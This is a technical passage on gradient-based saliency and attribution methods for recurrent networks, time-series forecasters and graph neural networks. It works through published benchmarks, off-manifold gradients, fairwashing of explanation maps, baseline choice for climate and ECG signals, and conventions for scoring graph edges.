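With a = 0.9, the first of 100 time steps is almost invisible in the saliency map. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) call this vanishing saliency in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*.

An LSTM is designed to remember for longer. Its memory c_t is the old memory multiplied by a forget gate f_t, plus new information, and its output at each step is h_t = o_t × tanh(c_t), where o_t is another gate. Both gates lie between 0 and 1. Once other terms have faded, the 2019 paper gives the slope from one step to the next as

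∂h_t/∂h_{t−1} ≈ o_t × (1 − tanh²(c_t)) × f_t

This exaggerates the decay. The memory passes directly from step to step, so along that path only the forget gates multiply at every step, and the other two factors apply once, at the end. If the forget gates average 0.9, the slope still shrinks as in the table's first row, but if they average 0.99, most of it remains after dozens of steps.

In the example with one number, the gradient is correct, because the first input really does have almost no effect. To find out whether LSTMs really ignore early inputs, Ismail and colleagues planted a signal at the beginning, middle or end of series with 100 steps and 100 features. They measured overlap with a weighted Jaccard similarity, which divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones:

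| | Steps 0–30 | Steps 30–70 | Steps 70–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, accuracy | 53.4% | 98.6% | 100% |
| LSTM, overlap | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.019 |
| With input-cell attention, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| With input-cell attention, overlap | 0.103 | 0.124 | 0.110 |

With the signal at the beginning, the LSTM was barely better than guessing, so a map that doesn't highlight those steps is probably right. The middle column is more worrying, because the network must have used the signal to reach 98.6 percent accuracy, yet the map's overlap with it was zero. Saturation could explain this, because if the network has already stored a firm decision, small changes to the inputs that led to it no longer affect the output.

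The overlap measure is poor, though, because it compares the scores with the absolute values of the inputs. A map whose slopes are all tiny gets almost zero even if it ranks every entry correctly. In 2021, Ismail and colleagues repeated the experiment using precision and recall, and both rose as the signal moved towards the end of the series.

The 2019 paper also has a convincing test on fMRI brain scans, in which the task was to tell what a person had been doing. Each recording ended with a rest period. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so that period contained no useful information. Yet it supplied more than 70 percent of the top tenth of entries in the LSTM's saliency map. Removing this top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2 percent, while removing the entries ranked highest in the map of the network with input-cell attention lowered it by 6 percent.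 The LSTM evidently relied on entries that its gradient had ranked too low.

Input-cell attention solves the problem by giving the gradient a direct path to every earlier step. But it changes the network's architecture, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing LSTM.

### Temporal Saliency Rescaling

For existing networks, the 2020 paper proposes Temporal Saliency Rescaling (TSR). It works on top of any saliency method and scores time steps and features separately:

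1. Compute the map for the original series.
2. Set all features at one time step to zero and compute the map again. Add up the absolute changes over the whole map to get that step's time relevance. Do this for every step.
3. Give a score of zero to every entry at steps whose time relevance is below a threshold.
4. At the remaining steps, set one feature to zero and compute the map again. The total change is the feature relevance.
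5. Multiply the two relevances to get the final score.

Take two features, a and b, over two steps, and let the output be S = a₁b₁ + a₂, with a₁ = 2, b₁ = 3 and a₂ = b₂ = 1:

| | a₁ | b₁ | a₂ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient with step 1 masked | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient with step 2 masked | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Time relevance of the step | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature relevance | 2 | 3 | – | – |
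| TSR score | 10 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Masking a₁ reduces the slope of b₁ from 2 to 0, so the feature relevance of a₁ is 2. Likewise, the feature relevance of b₁ is 3. Masking a₂ changes no slopes, so a₂ scores zero even though it contributes 1 to the output of 7. For a linear model, the TSR map would be zero everywhere. When combined with the plain gradient, TSR therefore measures how much an input affects the network's slopes, which is neither sensitivity nor contribution. Integrated gradients avoids this problem because setting an input to zero also changes that input's own score.

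The printed algorithm is ambiguous about step 4. Its wording says to mask feature i at time t, but its formula sets the feature to zero at all time steps. The difference matters for the cost, which the table gives as the number of maps needed in addition to the original one, for T steps and N features:

| | Formula | 50 × 50, no steps discarded | 50 × 50, 90% of steps discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
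| Feature masked at one step | T + T(1 − α)N | 2,550 | 300 |
| Feature masked at all steps | T + N | 100 | 100 |

In this formula, α is the share of steps discarded. The intended method is probably masking at one step, since the paper's supplement gives the first formula for TSR and presents the other calculation as a separate variant that needs less computation. Another variant masks features in groups. With groups of ten and no steps discarded, it needs 300 maps.

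The paper reports these results for the temporal convolutional network. The last two columns give the area under the accuracy curve as masking proceeds, where lower is better:

| | AUPR, Middle Box | AUPR, Moving Box | Accuracy area, Middle Box | Accuracy area, Moving Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 | 64.90 | 95.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.241 | 64.00 | 92.90 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.288 | 68.30 | 94.05 |
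| TSR with the gradient | 0.399 | 0.335 | 62.20 | 84.00 |

TSR clearly improves the plain gradient, especially on Moving Box. The score of 0.399 is harder to judge because the table has no random control. More than 35 percent of the entries in a normal-sized box layout are informative, so a random map would have a precision of about 0.35 at every masking level, which is higher than the gradient's AUPR on Middle Box. For this type of network, the gradient scores above chance in the 2021 averages, so the area calculation may lower all the scores, but a reader can't confirm this from the published figures.

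TSR did not help SmoothGrad, possibly because the changes between two noisy maps are mostly noise. Applied researchers have since adopted TSR. For example, *An Explainable Neural Radiomic Sequence Model with Spatiotemporal Continuity* (2025) combines it with integrated gradients to explain a network that assesses lung ventilation from CT scans.

### Training for cleaner gradients

*Saliency guided training*, the subject of the 2021 paper, changes the network instead of the map. At each training step, the software computes the input gradient, replaces the entries with the smallest gradients by random values, and runs the network on both versions of the input. The training loss is

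classification loss + λ × KL(original prediction, masked prediction)

where KL is a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The network therefore learns to give the same answer without the inputs that its gradient ranks lowest. On CIFAR-10, training took 124 passes through the data at 75 seconds each instead of 118 at 24 seconds, or about 3.3 times as long. It also needed twice the memory.

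On the 2020 benchmark, guided training raised the plain gradient's AUP margin over the random control from 0.106 to 0.168 for the temporal convolutional network, and from 0.060 to 0.118 for the LSTM with input-cell attention. The margin stayed negative for the ordinary LSTM (−0.113 before, −0.119 after) and the transformer (−0.054 before, −0.062 after). The paper reports that guided training removed the LSTM's bias towards late steps on three simpler datasets, but the benchmark averages suggest that this improvement doesn't carry over to harder tasks. As with adversarial training, the method produces a new network, so the cleaner map doesn't explain the original one.

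### Positive and negative effects that cancel

New methods are still tested on synthetic series with planted features. *CoLaX* (2026) reports areas under the precision and recall curves on four synthetic datasets, and *xaitimesynth* (2026) is a software package for such tests. But recent comparisons often leave out the plain gradient. The three described next test integrated gradients and related methods instead, so the evidence on the plain gradient still comes mostly from the 2020 and 2021 results.

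*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) argues that deletion tests have underrated integrated gradients. Suppose removing input A lowers a probability by 0.3, removing B raises it by 0.3, and removing either C or D lowers it by 0.1. A good map ranks A and B first, but removing both leaves the probability unchanged. A worse map that ranks C and D first scores higher on the test because removing them lowers the probability by 0.2.

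Their alternative, cumulative prediction difference (CPD), removes the inputs one at a time and adds up the size of every change along the way:

CPD = Σ_k ‖F(x_k) − F(x_{k+1})‖₁

Here x_k is the series after k removals and F gives the probabilities of all classes. If we count only the one probability in the example, the good map scores 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and the worse one scores 0.2.

The test used hospital records from the MIMIC-III database and a recurrent network that predicts whether a patient will die. The middle column shows the share of predictions that stayed the same after removing the top 10 percent of entries, so lower is better. Extrmask and ContraLSP learn a mask for each series.

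| | Predictions unchanged | CPD after 50 removals |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, ranked by signed score | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked by absolute score | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| Extrmask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |

The first two rows use the same scores and differ only in how they treat the sign. Integrated gradients has the best result in the middle column with signs and one of the worst without them. The signed ranking removes only inputs that support the prediction, so their effects add up. This is good evidence that the usual test favours methods whose top inputs all push in the same direction.

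CPD counts movement in either direction, so an input order that makes the prediction swing back and forth scores well. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that alternating positive and negative inputs could inflate the score. The comparison on hospital records also has no random control.

Their own method, TIMING, modifies integrated gradients. Ordinary integrated gradients with an all-zero reference input scales down the whole series, which preserves its shape and can produce inputs unlike any in the training data. TIMING keeps randomly chosen segments at their real values while scaling the rest, then averages over many random choices of segments. The scores no longer add up to the change in output. The improvement over integrated gradients was small on the hospital records but large on data from industrial boilers, where CPD rose from 0.752 to 1.578 with zeros as the replacement values.

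The ranking was different on planted signals. On the synthetic Switch-Feature dataset, integrated gradients scored lower than ContraLSP on AUP (0.918 against 0.970) and AUR (0.433 against 0.851), but higher on CPD (0.196 against 0.158). Jang and colleagues give priority to CPD because nothing guarantees that a network uses the planted entries. That is a fair objection to the synthetic data, but it doesn't show that CPD measures explanations correctly.

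Other work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that these scores depend heavily on the design of the test. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) found that the effect of altering highlighted inputs can vary considerably between classes in the same dataset. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer et al., 2025) therefore compares such tests with planted ground truth for each class. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested its method both with realistic replacements for the removed parts and with neutral ones that look unlike real data. On synthetic series, the method scored 0.872 with the realistic replacements and −0.184 with the neutral ones. The higher score came from the test that more closely resembles the method, which itself uses realistic replacements.

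### Which moments matter

Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) compared gradient methods with TimeSliver, a network designed to be interpretable. TimeSliver sorts the values of each feature into bins, counts the bins in short windows and combines the counts with learned features of those windows. Because this combination is linear, TimeSliver can calculate each window's contribution to the prediction. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for time points on four synthetic datasets. TimeX++ is another recent explanation method for time series.

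| | FreqSum | SeqComb-UV | SeqComb-MV | LowVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random control | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| TimeX++ | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| TimeSliver | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

All the gradient methods beat chance, but TimeSliver scores far higher. However, TimeSliver explains its own predictions, while the gradient methods explain those of a convolutional network. Part of the gap could therefore come from differences in how the two networks use the planted signal, rather than from the explanation methods.

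On real data, the gap between TimeSliver and integrated gradients nearly disappears in two cases out of three. Here the team kept only the highest-ranked time points, retrained the networks (as ROAR does after removing them), and measured the area under the accuracy curve for up to 20 percent of the points, so the maximum is 20:

| | Sleep recordings | Machine faults | Animal sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
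| Random control | 9.33 | 8.89 | 9.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.24 | 14.76 | 8.34 |
| TimeSliver | 14.52 | 14.99 | 11.35 |

Integrated gradients was almost as good as TimeSliver on sleep recordings and machine faults but worse than random on animal sounds. This may be because the sounds were represented as frequencies over time, where an all-zero reference input may mean something different. The objections to ROAR also apply to this test.

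These tests score only time points, not features. Saliency maps already identified time points fairly well in 2020, so the results don't show whether newer methods still conflate time and feature. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) argues that a map along the time axis is not always informative and proposes maps over other representations, such as frequencies.

### Recommendation systems

In *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution*, Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (September 2026) tested which past interactions lead a recommendation system to its prediction. One task was to predict whether someone would watch a short video for at least 18 seconds from their last 100 or 1,000 interactions. The other was to predict the next film a person would rate from the previous 200.

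They trained two copies of each network to avoid measuring the effect of blanked-out inputs on a network that had never seen any. The first copy, trained normally, supplies the attribution scores. The second, trained with a random 5 percent of interactions blanked out, measures the effect of removing them. They ranked the interactions by score, divided them into groups of 5 percent, blanked out one group at a time, and correlated each group's average score with the probability that remained. A correlation of −1 is ideal, because blanking out higher-scoring groups should leave a lower probability. GradientSHAP, one of the methods, averages gradients at random points between reference inputs and the input, then multiplies the gradients by the difference between the input and the references. The results for a convolutional network follow.

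| | Videos, 100 interactions | Videos, 1,000 interactions | Films, 200 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random control | −0.071 | 0.064 | −0.012 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.972 | −0.908 | −0.952 |
| GradientSHAP | −0.986 | −0.940 | −0.792 |
| DeepLIFT | −0.976 | −0.934 | −0.799 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.067 | 0.458 | 0.021 |

TimeSliver, which shares its first author with this benchmark, scored −0.961, −0.888 and −0.841. Integrated gradients therefore did at least as well on these tasks as a network designed to produce its own explanations. Grad-CAM was no better than chance, although it had done well on TimeSliver's synthetic data. Attention weights were erratic. For one transformer, the correlation was −0.951 on the film task but 0.930, close to the worst possible result, on the shorter video task.

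The two-copy design is a sensible compromise between plain deletion and ROAR because it needs only one additional network for all the methods. However, it assumes that the second copy relies on the same interactions as the first.

Correlations this close to −1 are less impressive than they look, because they depend on only about 20 groups and don't measure how far the probability falls. A fall from 0.70 to 0.69 can correlate as strongly as one from 0.70 to 0.30. Each group's probability is also an average over all test sequences, so errors can cancel out. A method could therefore score −0.97 and still give many users a misleading explanation.

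## Time series: forecasting models that agree on the data but differ in gradient

The values in a time series are usually correlated. Today's temperature depends on yesterday's, and a fever tends to raise the heart rate. A gradient describes how the forecast changes when one value changes and all the others stay fixed, which may never happen in the process that generates the data. Two forecasting models can therefore make identical forecasts for every series that can occur and still have different saliency maps.

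### Three functions and an irrelevant input

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) shows this with functions simple enough to check by hand. Each takes the last two values of a series, x₁ and x₂, and forecasts the next one:

f₁ = βx₂

f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁

f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁)

The constants β, γ and δ are nonzero. The function f₁ ignores x₁, and f₂ uses it. The formula for f₃ also contains x₁, but the paper applies f₃ to a process in which x₂ always equals δx₁, so the bracket is always zero and f₃ makes the same forecasts as f₁. The paper concludes that x₁ should score zero for both f₁ and f₃. It tests f₂ on a process with added noise, where x₁ and x₂ can vary separately and x₁ should have a positive score.

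The gradient of f₃ doesn't meet this requirement. With x₂ held fixed, raising x₁ by a small amount changes f₃ by −γδ times that amount, so

∂f₃/∂x₁ = −γδ

The bracket is zero at every real input, but the derivative depends on how fast the bracket changes, not on its value. The table shows the average strength of the scores for x₁:

| | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
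| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

If γ and δ are both 0.5, gradient saliency should give 0.5 for f₂ and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for f₃. If x₁ also follows a standard normal distribution and the reference input is zero, integrated gradients should multiply both scores by the average distance of x₁ from zero, about 0.8. *Time Interpret* (Enguehard, 2023) introduced temporal integrated gradients, which cuts the series off at each time step and varies only the last remaining step. Neither this method nor SmoothGrad's noise changes these scores, because the slopes are the same everywhere.

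The paper correctly attributes the nonzero scores for f₃ to behaviour off the data. Each slope describes the effect of moving x₁ alone, which would break the relation x₂ = δx₁. However, the methods compute these slopes at realistic inputs in this test. The reference input (0, 0) satisfies the relation, and so does every point that integrated gradients uses on the straight line from there to a real input. A more realistic reference input or path therefore wouldn't help.

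### A drug that halves every hour

Suppose the concentration of a drug in a patient's blood halves every hour. Let x₁ be the concentration an hour ago and x₂ the concentration now, and let all three constants equal 0.5. Then f₁ = 0.5x₂, and f₃ simplifies to x₂ − 0.25x₁.

| | An hour ago | Now | Forecast of f₁ | Forecast of f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dose | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Larger dose | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
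| Only the older value changed | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |

The functions agree on the first two rows, which can occur. The third row cannot occur, because a concentration of 10 would have fallen to 5. The gradients are (0, 0.5) for f₁ and (−0.25, 1) for f₃, and their predictions differ only for inputs that cannot occur, like the third row. In this process, x₂ rises by 0.5 when x₁ rises by 1, and both gradients then predict a rise of 0.25 in the output.

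A completeness check doesn't reveal the difference either. For the ordinary dose and a reference input of zero, integrated gradients gives the two values scores of 0 and 2 under f₁, and −2 and 4 under f₃. Both pairs add up to the forecast of 2.

### Is the score wrong?

The objection to the score is that the third row never occurs in real data. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argues more generally that real data satisfy constraints that spliced inputs break. Sarpong and Commey call a model's behaviour on such inputs extrapolation.

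Training also leaves this behaviour undetermined. Every training input in the drug example is a multiple of (2, 1), so when a linear model learns the forecast by gradient descent, every update to its two weights is also a multiple of (2, 1). Training therefore never changes the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to (2, 1). If the weights start at zero, the model learns 0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂, which also forecasts 2 for the ordinary dose but ranks the older value first. If the starting weights are random, the ranking depends partly on chance.

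The argument for the score is that the model's forecast really would change if the older reading did. If that reading is entered as 18 instead of 8, f₁ still forecasts 2, but f₃ forecasts −0.5, an impossible concentration. If another medicine speeds up the drug's removal, so that its concentration falls from 10 to 4 in an hour, it would fall to 1.6 in the next hour at the same rate. f₃ forecasts 1.5, which is closer than the 2 forecast by f₁. Anyone choosing between the two models would want to know about these differences, and couldn't learn about them from the models' forecasts on past data.

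The score is correct as a measure of sensitivity. The alternative is also harder to define than it looks. On this process, f₁ makes the same forecasts as 0.25x₁, which uses only the older value, so we can't tell which value a model uses from its forecasts on this data. The paper's second condition for a good explanation is that an input should score zero if it adds nothing once the other inputs are known. Under a strict reading, x₂ must also score zero because x₁ determines it, which leaves no input to explain the forecast.

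Methods designed to stay close to the data did not solve the problem in the paper's tests. FIT and WinIT replace a removed value with one that is plausible given the rest of the series, and Dynamask replaces it with something like a local average. All three correctly gave x₁ a score of 0.00 for f₁ and f₃. But for f₂, which does use x₁, FIT and WinIT also gave it 0.00, and Dynamask gave it 0.01. A method that always returned zero would have done as well as FIT and WinIT. The paper counts Dynamask's 0.01 as a success but counts the same score from another method, TS-MULE, as a false alarm for f₁.

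The experiment uses functions written by hand, so it shows that f₃ is possible and not how often a trained network resembles it.

### Choosing the map without changing the predictions

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) had already proved a much more general result in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. If the data vary in far fewer directions than there are inputs, a second model can match the first model's outputs on all the data and have almost any chosen gradient map. With suitably scaled maps, the mean squared difference between the second model's map and the chosen one is at most d/D, where d is the number of directions in which the data vary and D is the number of inputs.

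Their simplest example is a bank's loan model that gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds taxes as a third input, always 40 percent of income. It can then add 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score, which is zero for every applicant. No decision changes, but the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. An explanation based on these weights suggests that the bank considers only applicants' finances.

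They also retrained image networks so that the explanation map showed the number 42, whatever the image. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent.

To fix this, they keep only the part of the gradient that points in directions in which the data can vary. In the drug example, this gives f₁ and f₃ the same map, (0.2, 0.1), as it should if only behaviour on the data counts. But the map ranks the older value first, although f₁ never uses it. For real data, the directions also have to be estimated, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

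Methods that generate realistic replacements, such as the one by Menadjiev and colleagues, need an additional model. Sarpong and Commey point out that this model also has to be checked.

### Which purpose needs which answer

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two versions of the Shapley value and argue that the choice between them depends on the application. The first changes inputs independently, even if the resulting combination is impossible. The second respects correlations, so an input can get credit for information it shares with others. When they trained a linear model to predict deaths without using body mass index, the second version still gave body mass index some of the credit.

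For a loan model, they replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the features were ranked by the version that changes inputs independently. For gene data, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The version that accounts for correlations found more of the 40, because the sparse model being explained tended to use only one gene from a correlated group.

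In forecasting too, the plain gradient is useful for some purposes and not others. An engineer who wants to know how a broken sensor would affect a forecast needs it, because the fault changes one input and leaves the others alone. Someone preparing a model for new conditions also needs it, because old correlations between inputs may no longer hold. The plain gradient is of little use to a scientist studying the process itself when inputs move together, because training doesn't determine their separate slopes. The scientist should treat those inputs as a group.

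An auditor looking for discrimination can't rely on the plain gradient, because the model's owner can change much of it without changing the predictions on the data. Shapley values that freely combine feature values from different inputs have the same weakness. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes models that rely entirely on a sensitive feature such as race, but where that feature's score is zero because the model's behaviour has been altered on inputs unlike the data.

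### A system with known equations

For most data, nobody knows the correct response to an impossible input. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses the Lorenz-63 system, where the equations supply it. Edward Lorenz published the system in 1963 as a simplified model of convection:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The state (x, y, z) settles onto a butterfly-shaped set called the attractor. It circles one of the two lobes for a while, then crosses to the other. Near the crossing, a tiny difference can change which lobe comes next. States off the attractor don't persist, but the equations still determine what would follow from them, so there is a correct answer for the effect of changing x alone.

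The study trained a network to forecast the state 0.25 time units ahead, and the network's forecasts explained 99.99 percent of the variance. Gradient saliency was highest near the crossing, where x and y are both close to zero. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by those near-zero values, so it gave x and y little credit there. Across the attractor, the signed scores of gradient saliency were almost uncorrelated with those of gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation (correlations between −0.08 and 0.02).

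To test each method against the quantity it is meant to estimate, the study derived three ground truths from the equations: the true slope, that slope multiplied by the state, and the average slope along a path from a reference input. The magnitude of a method's scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching ground truth, except for one version of layer-wise relevance propagation. Correlations with a mismatched ground truth were only 0.19 to 0.33.

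Inside the lobes, where the network's forecasts were best, its explanations agreed least with the equations. According to the study, this is because errors grow slowly there, so a network can have the wrong slopes and still forecast well. The shape of the attractor may also contribute. Each lobe is almost flat, so the training data contain little information about changes perpendicular to it, as in the drug example. The study also measured agreement by comparing directions, and agreement is probably easier to achieve when one direction dominates, as it does near the crossing.

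The same gap can appear in real weather models. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes work by Tian, Holdaway and Kleist on GraphCast, an AI weather model. GraphCast's computed gradients were numerically exact, but they overestimated the effect of moisture by a factor of ten compared with a conventional weather model. They therefore described GraphCast correctly but apparently not the atmosphere. For the cyclone Xynthia, by contrast, another AI model and a physics-based one highlighted the same narrow band of moist air.

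### Reference inputs for physical signals

Physical signals often have no obvious neutral reference input. The Lorenz system, for example, never visits the all-zero state. If the analyst standardises the data, zero becomes the average state, which lies between the attractor's lobes and may not be realistic either.

When the reference was the average state, integrated gradients gave the two lobes roughly similar scores. When the reference was a state at the far edge of the left lobe, scores were near zero on that side and grew towards the right. The study also computed Shapley values, using real states close to the explained one as references, and the resulting map resembled gradient saliency. This makes sense because both then describe the effect of small changes.

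In climate data, each reference can correspond to a sensible question. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, trained a network to estimate the average global temperature, with short-term fluctuations removed, from a map of one year's temperatures. For a simulated 2022, it estimated 15.4 °C. They explained this estimate with four reference maps:

| Reference map | Network's estimate for it | Difference to explain | Regions with the strongest scores |
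|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | Tropics and middle latitudes |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |

The first map explains why the Earth isn't frozen, which is unlikely to be a climate scientist's question, while the second explains what made 2022 warmer than the nineteenth century. DeepSHAP and integrated gradients gave almost the same maps when they used the same reference, so the differences come from the reference, not the method.

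### Heartbeats that start at different moments

Zero is also the usual reference for time series, as Jang and colleagues note. *CardioLoom* (2026), a large model for electrocardiograms (ECGs), uses an all-zero recording. The choice doesn't always matter much. Šarčević and Frid (2026) explained a network that detects depression from brain recordings in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*. Their ranking of the 19 channels stayed fairly stable when they changed the reference. But they had averaged the scores over time and people, which could hide large differences at individual moments.

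In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) object to using an all-zero signal as the reference input, because no heart produces one. Cardiologists compare an ECG with one taken at rest, so the team used a recording made while sitting instead. The reference recording should ideally come from the same person, because heartbeats differ between people.

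A resting recording may start at a different point in the heartbeat from the ECG being explained. If a peak in one signal lines up with a flat stretch in the other, integrated gradients multiplies by a large difference there, even if the heartbeats are identical. Getnet and colleagues therefore try shifting the resting recording to every position within one heartbeat, moving values pushed off one end to the other, and keep the position where the two signals match best. If the ECG starts a little later, the reference moves with it, so the scores should stay attached to the same parts of the heartbeat. This also requires the network to respond in the same way to shifted signals, which the alignment can't guarantee.

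Getnet and colleagues tested this on 54 people doing seven activities, from sitting to running, with a network that recognised the activity with 98.5 percent accuracy. A heartbeat appears in an ECG as a small P wave, a tall spike called the QRS complex and a broader T wave. The parts around the P and T waves had the highest scores, while the QRS complex consistently scored low. They attribute the low scores to exercise changing the QRS complex least.

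The alignment could produce the same pattern. The tall spikes largely determine which shift matches best, so the chosen shift tends to line them up. If two aligned spikes are equally tall, their difference is zero, and so is the score, however strongly the network responds to the spike. A single shift also can't align every beat if the heart beats once a second at rest and twice a second during a run. The paper doesn't compare its maps with ones made from an unshifted or all-zero reference, so the low scores for the QRS complex may reflect the network, the alignment or both. A plain gradient map would be a useful check because it doesn't multiply by the difference, so it could still give the spike a high score.

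## Graph networks: the gradient baseline in the GNNExplainer comparison

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, so its meaning is less clear for a graph edge, such as a bond between two atoms, which is either present or absent, than for the brightness of a pixel. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) argued in *GNNExplainer* that gradients are unsuitable for explaining graph neural networks. They introduced a method of the same name and compared it with a gradient baseline. GNNExplainer scored higher on all four of their synthetic tests, but a later analysis found that in simple networks it mostly follows the sign of the gradient.

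### Message passing and its two gradients

A layer of a GNN updates the nodes in three steps:

1. For each edge, it computes a message from the current representations of the two nodes and the type of edge.
2. For each node, it combines the incoming messages, for example by adding them up or taking the largest.
3. It computes the node's new representation from the combined message and the old representation.

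A node starts as a list of features, such as an atom's element and charge, and the gradient with respect to these features works as it does for pixels. Edges are harder to explain with gradients. Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019) point out in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* that an edge without features of its own receives no gradient, although its presence may matter a great deal.

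The usual solution is to multiply each message by an edge weight ω, which is 1 for every existing edge, and differentiate with respect to that weight. Sun, Valente and colleagues (2021), in *Preserve, Promote, or Attack?*, justify this *edge gradient* with the same first-order approximation that Simonyan and colleagues used for images. A positive edge gradient means that slightly increasing the edge's weight would raise the class score. Pairs of nodes without an edge also have a gradient, which describes the effect of adding an edge with a very small weight.

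The two gradients can give quite different pictures. Suppose a single layer computes a node's score from its neighbours u as

z = Σ_u ω_u (w · x_u)

where x_u holds the features of neighbour u and w is a list of trained weights. The gradient with respect to any neighbour's features is w, so a node map gives all the neighbours the same score. The gradient with respect to an edge weight is w · x_u, the amount that this neighbour adds to z. Since existing edges have a weight of 1, the edge gradient always equals gradient times input for that edge, and in this network it measures contribution.

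Baldassarre and Azizpour trained a GNN to predict who is ill after one step of an epidemic, in which sick people infect their neighbours unless the neighbour is immune or the connection is virtual. In one example, person 1 infects person 2. The gradient map gave person 2 a high score because being sicker at the start would make that person sicker at the end. Layer-wise relevance propagation instead credited person 1's illness and the non-virtual connection, which is closer to how people would explain the infection. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) states more generally that sensitivity "does not reflect importance accurately".

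The map also depends on how the network combines messages. If it takes the largest message instead of the sum, the gradient flows back to only one neighbour. A person with two sick neighbours may then seem to have caught the disease from one in particular, when either could have passed it on.

A node can even be essential and have a feature gradient of zero. This happens in a chain A–B–C with two layers that each replace every node's value with the sum of its neighbours' values. If the initial values are a, b and c, then B holds a + c after one layer, and A holds a + c after two. A's final value doesn't depend on b, so the gradient with respect to b is zero, but without B, A would receive nothing. Self-loops, which let each node keep its own value from one layer to the next, prevent this.

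Llorente, Fawzy and colleagues (2023) found a large effect of this kind in *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*. They trained two-layer networks without self-loops on Cora, a set of scientific papers linked by citations. For one common type of GNN, deleting every neighbour with a nonzero gradient left 61 percent of classifications unchanged, whereas deleting all neighbours left only 17 percent. GNNExplainer had the same problem when they used it to score nodes instead of edges.

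### Five scores with similar names

Most nodes have several features, so a saliency method has to combine the slopes into one score. Baldassarre and Azizpour add up the squared slopes. *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, 2019) replaces negative slopes with zero and then takes the L2 norm. Llorente and colleagues average the absolute values, because a norm can give too much weight to a few features with large slopes. They also object that discarding negative slopes departs from the original definition of a saliency map.

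For edges, Ying and colleagues use the gradient of the training loss with respect to the edge weights and call it GRAD. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) compares its method with both GRAD and a baseline called "Gradient". "Gradient" scores each edge by averaging Pope and colleagues' scores for the two nodes it connects.

These choices can change the ranking even in a graph with three nodes. Let A have the neighbours B and C, and let the score for A be

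S = 4a₁ + ω_B m(b) + ω_C m(c), where m(x) = ReLU(3x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(−5x₂)

With the features a = (1, 1), b = (2, 1) and c = (−2, −1), B sends a message of 3 and C a message of 5, so S is 12. The node scores are as follows:

| | Slopes | Sum of squares | Mean absolute value | Norm of positive slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 16 | 2 | **4** |
| B | (3, −3) | 18 | **3** | 3 |
| C | (0, −5) | **25** | 2.5 | 0 |

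Each convention puts a different node first. The edge scores disagree too:

| | Edge gradient | Average of the ends, sum of squares | Average of the ends, norm of positive slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 3 | 17 | **3.5** |
| A–C | **5** | **20.5** | 2 |

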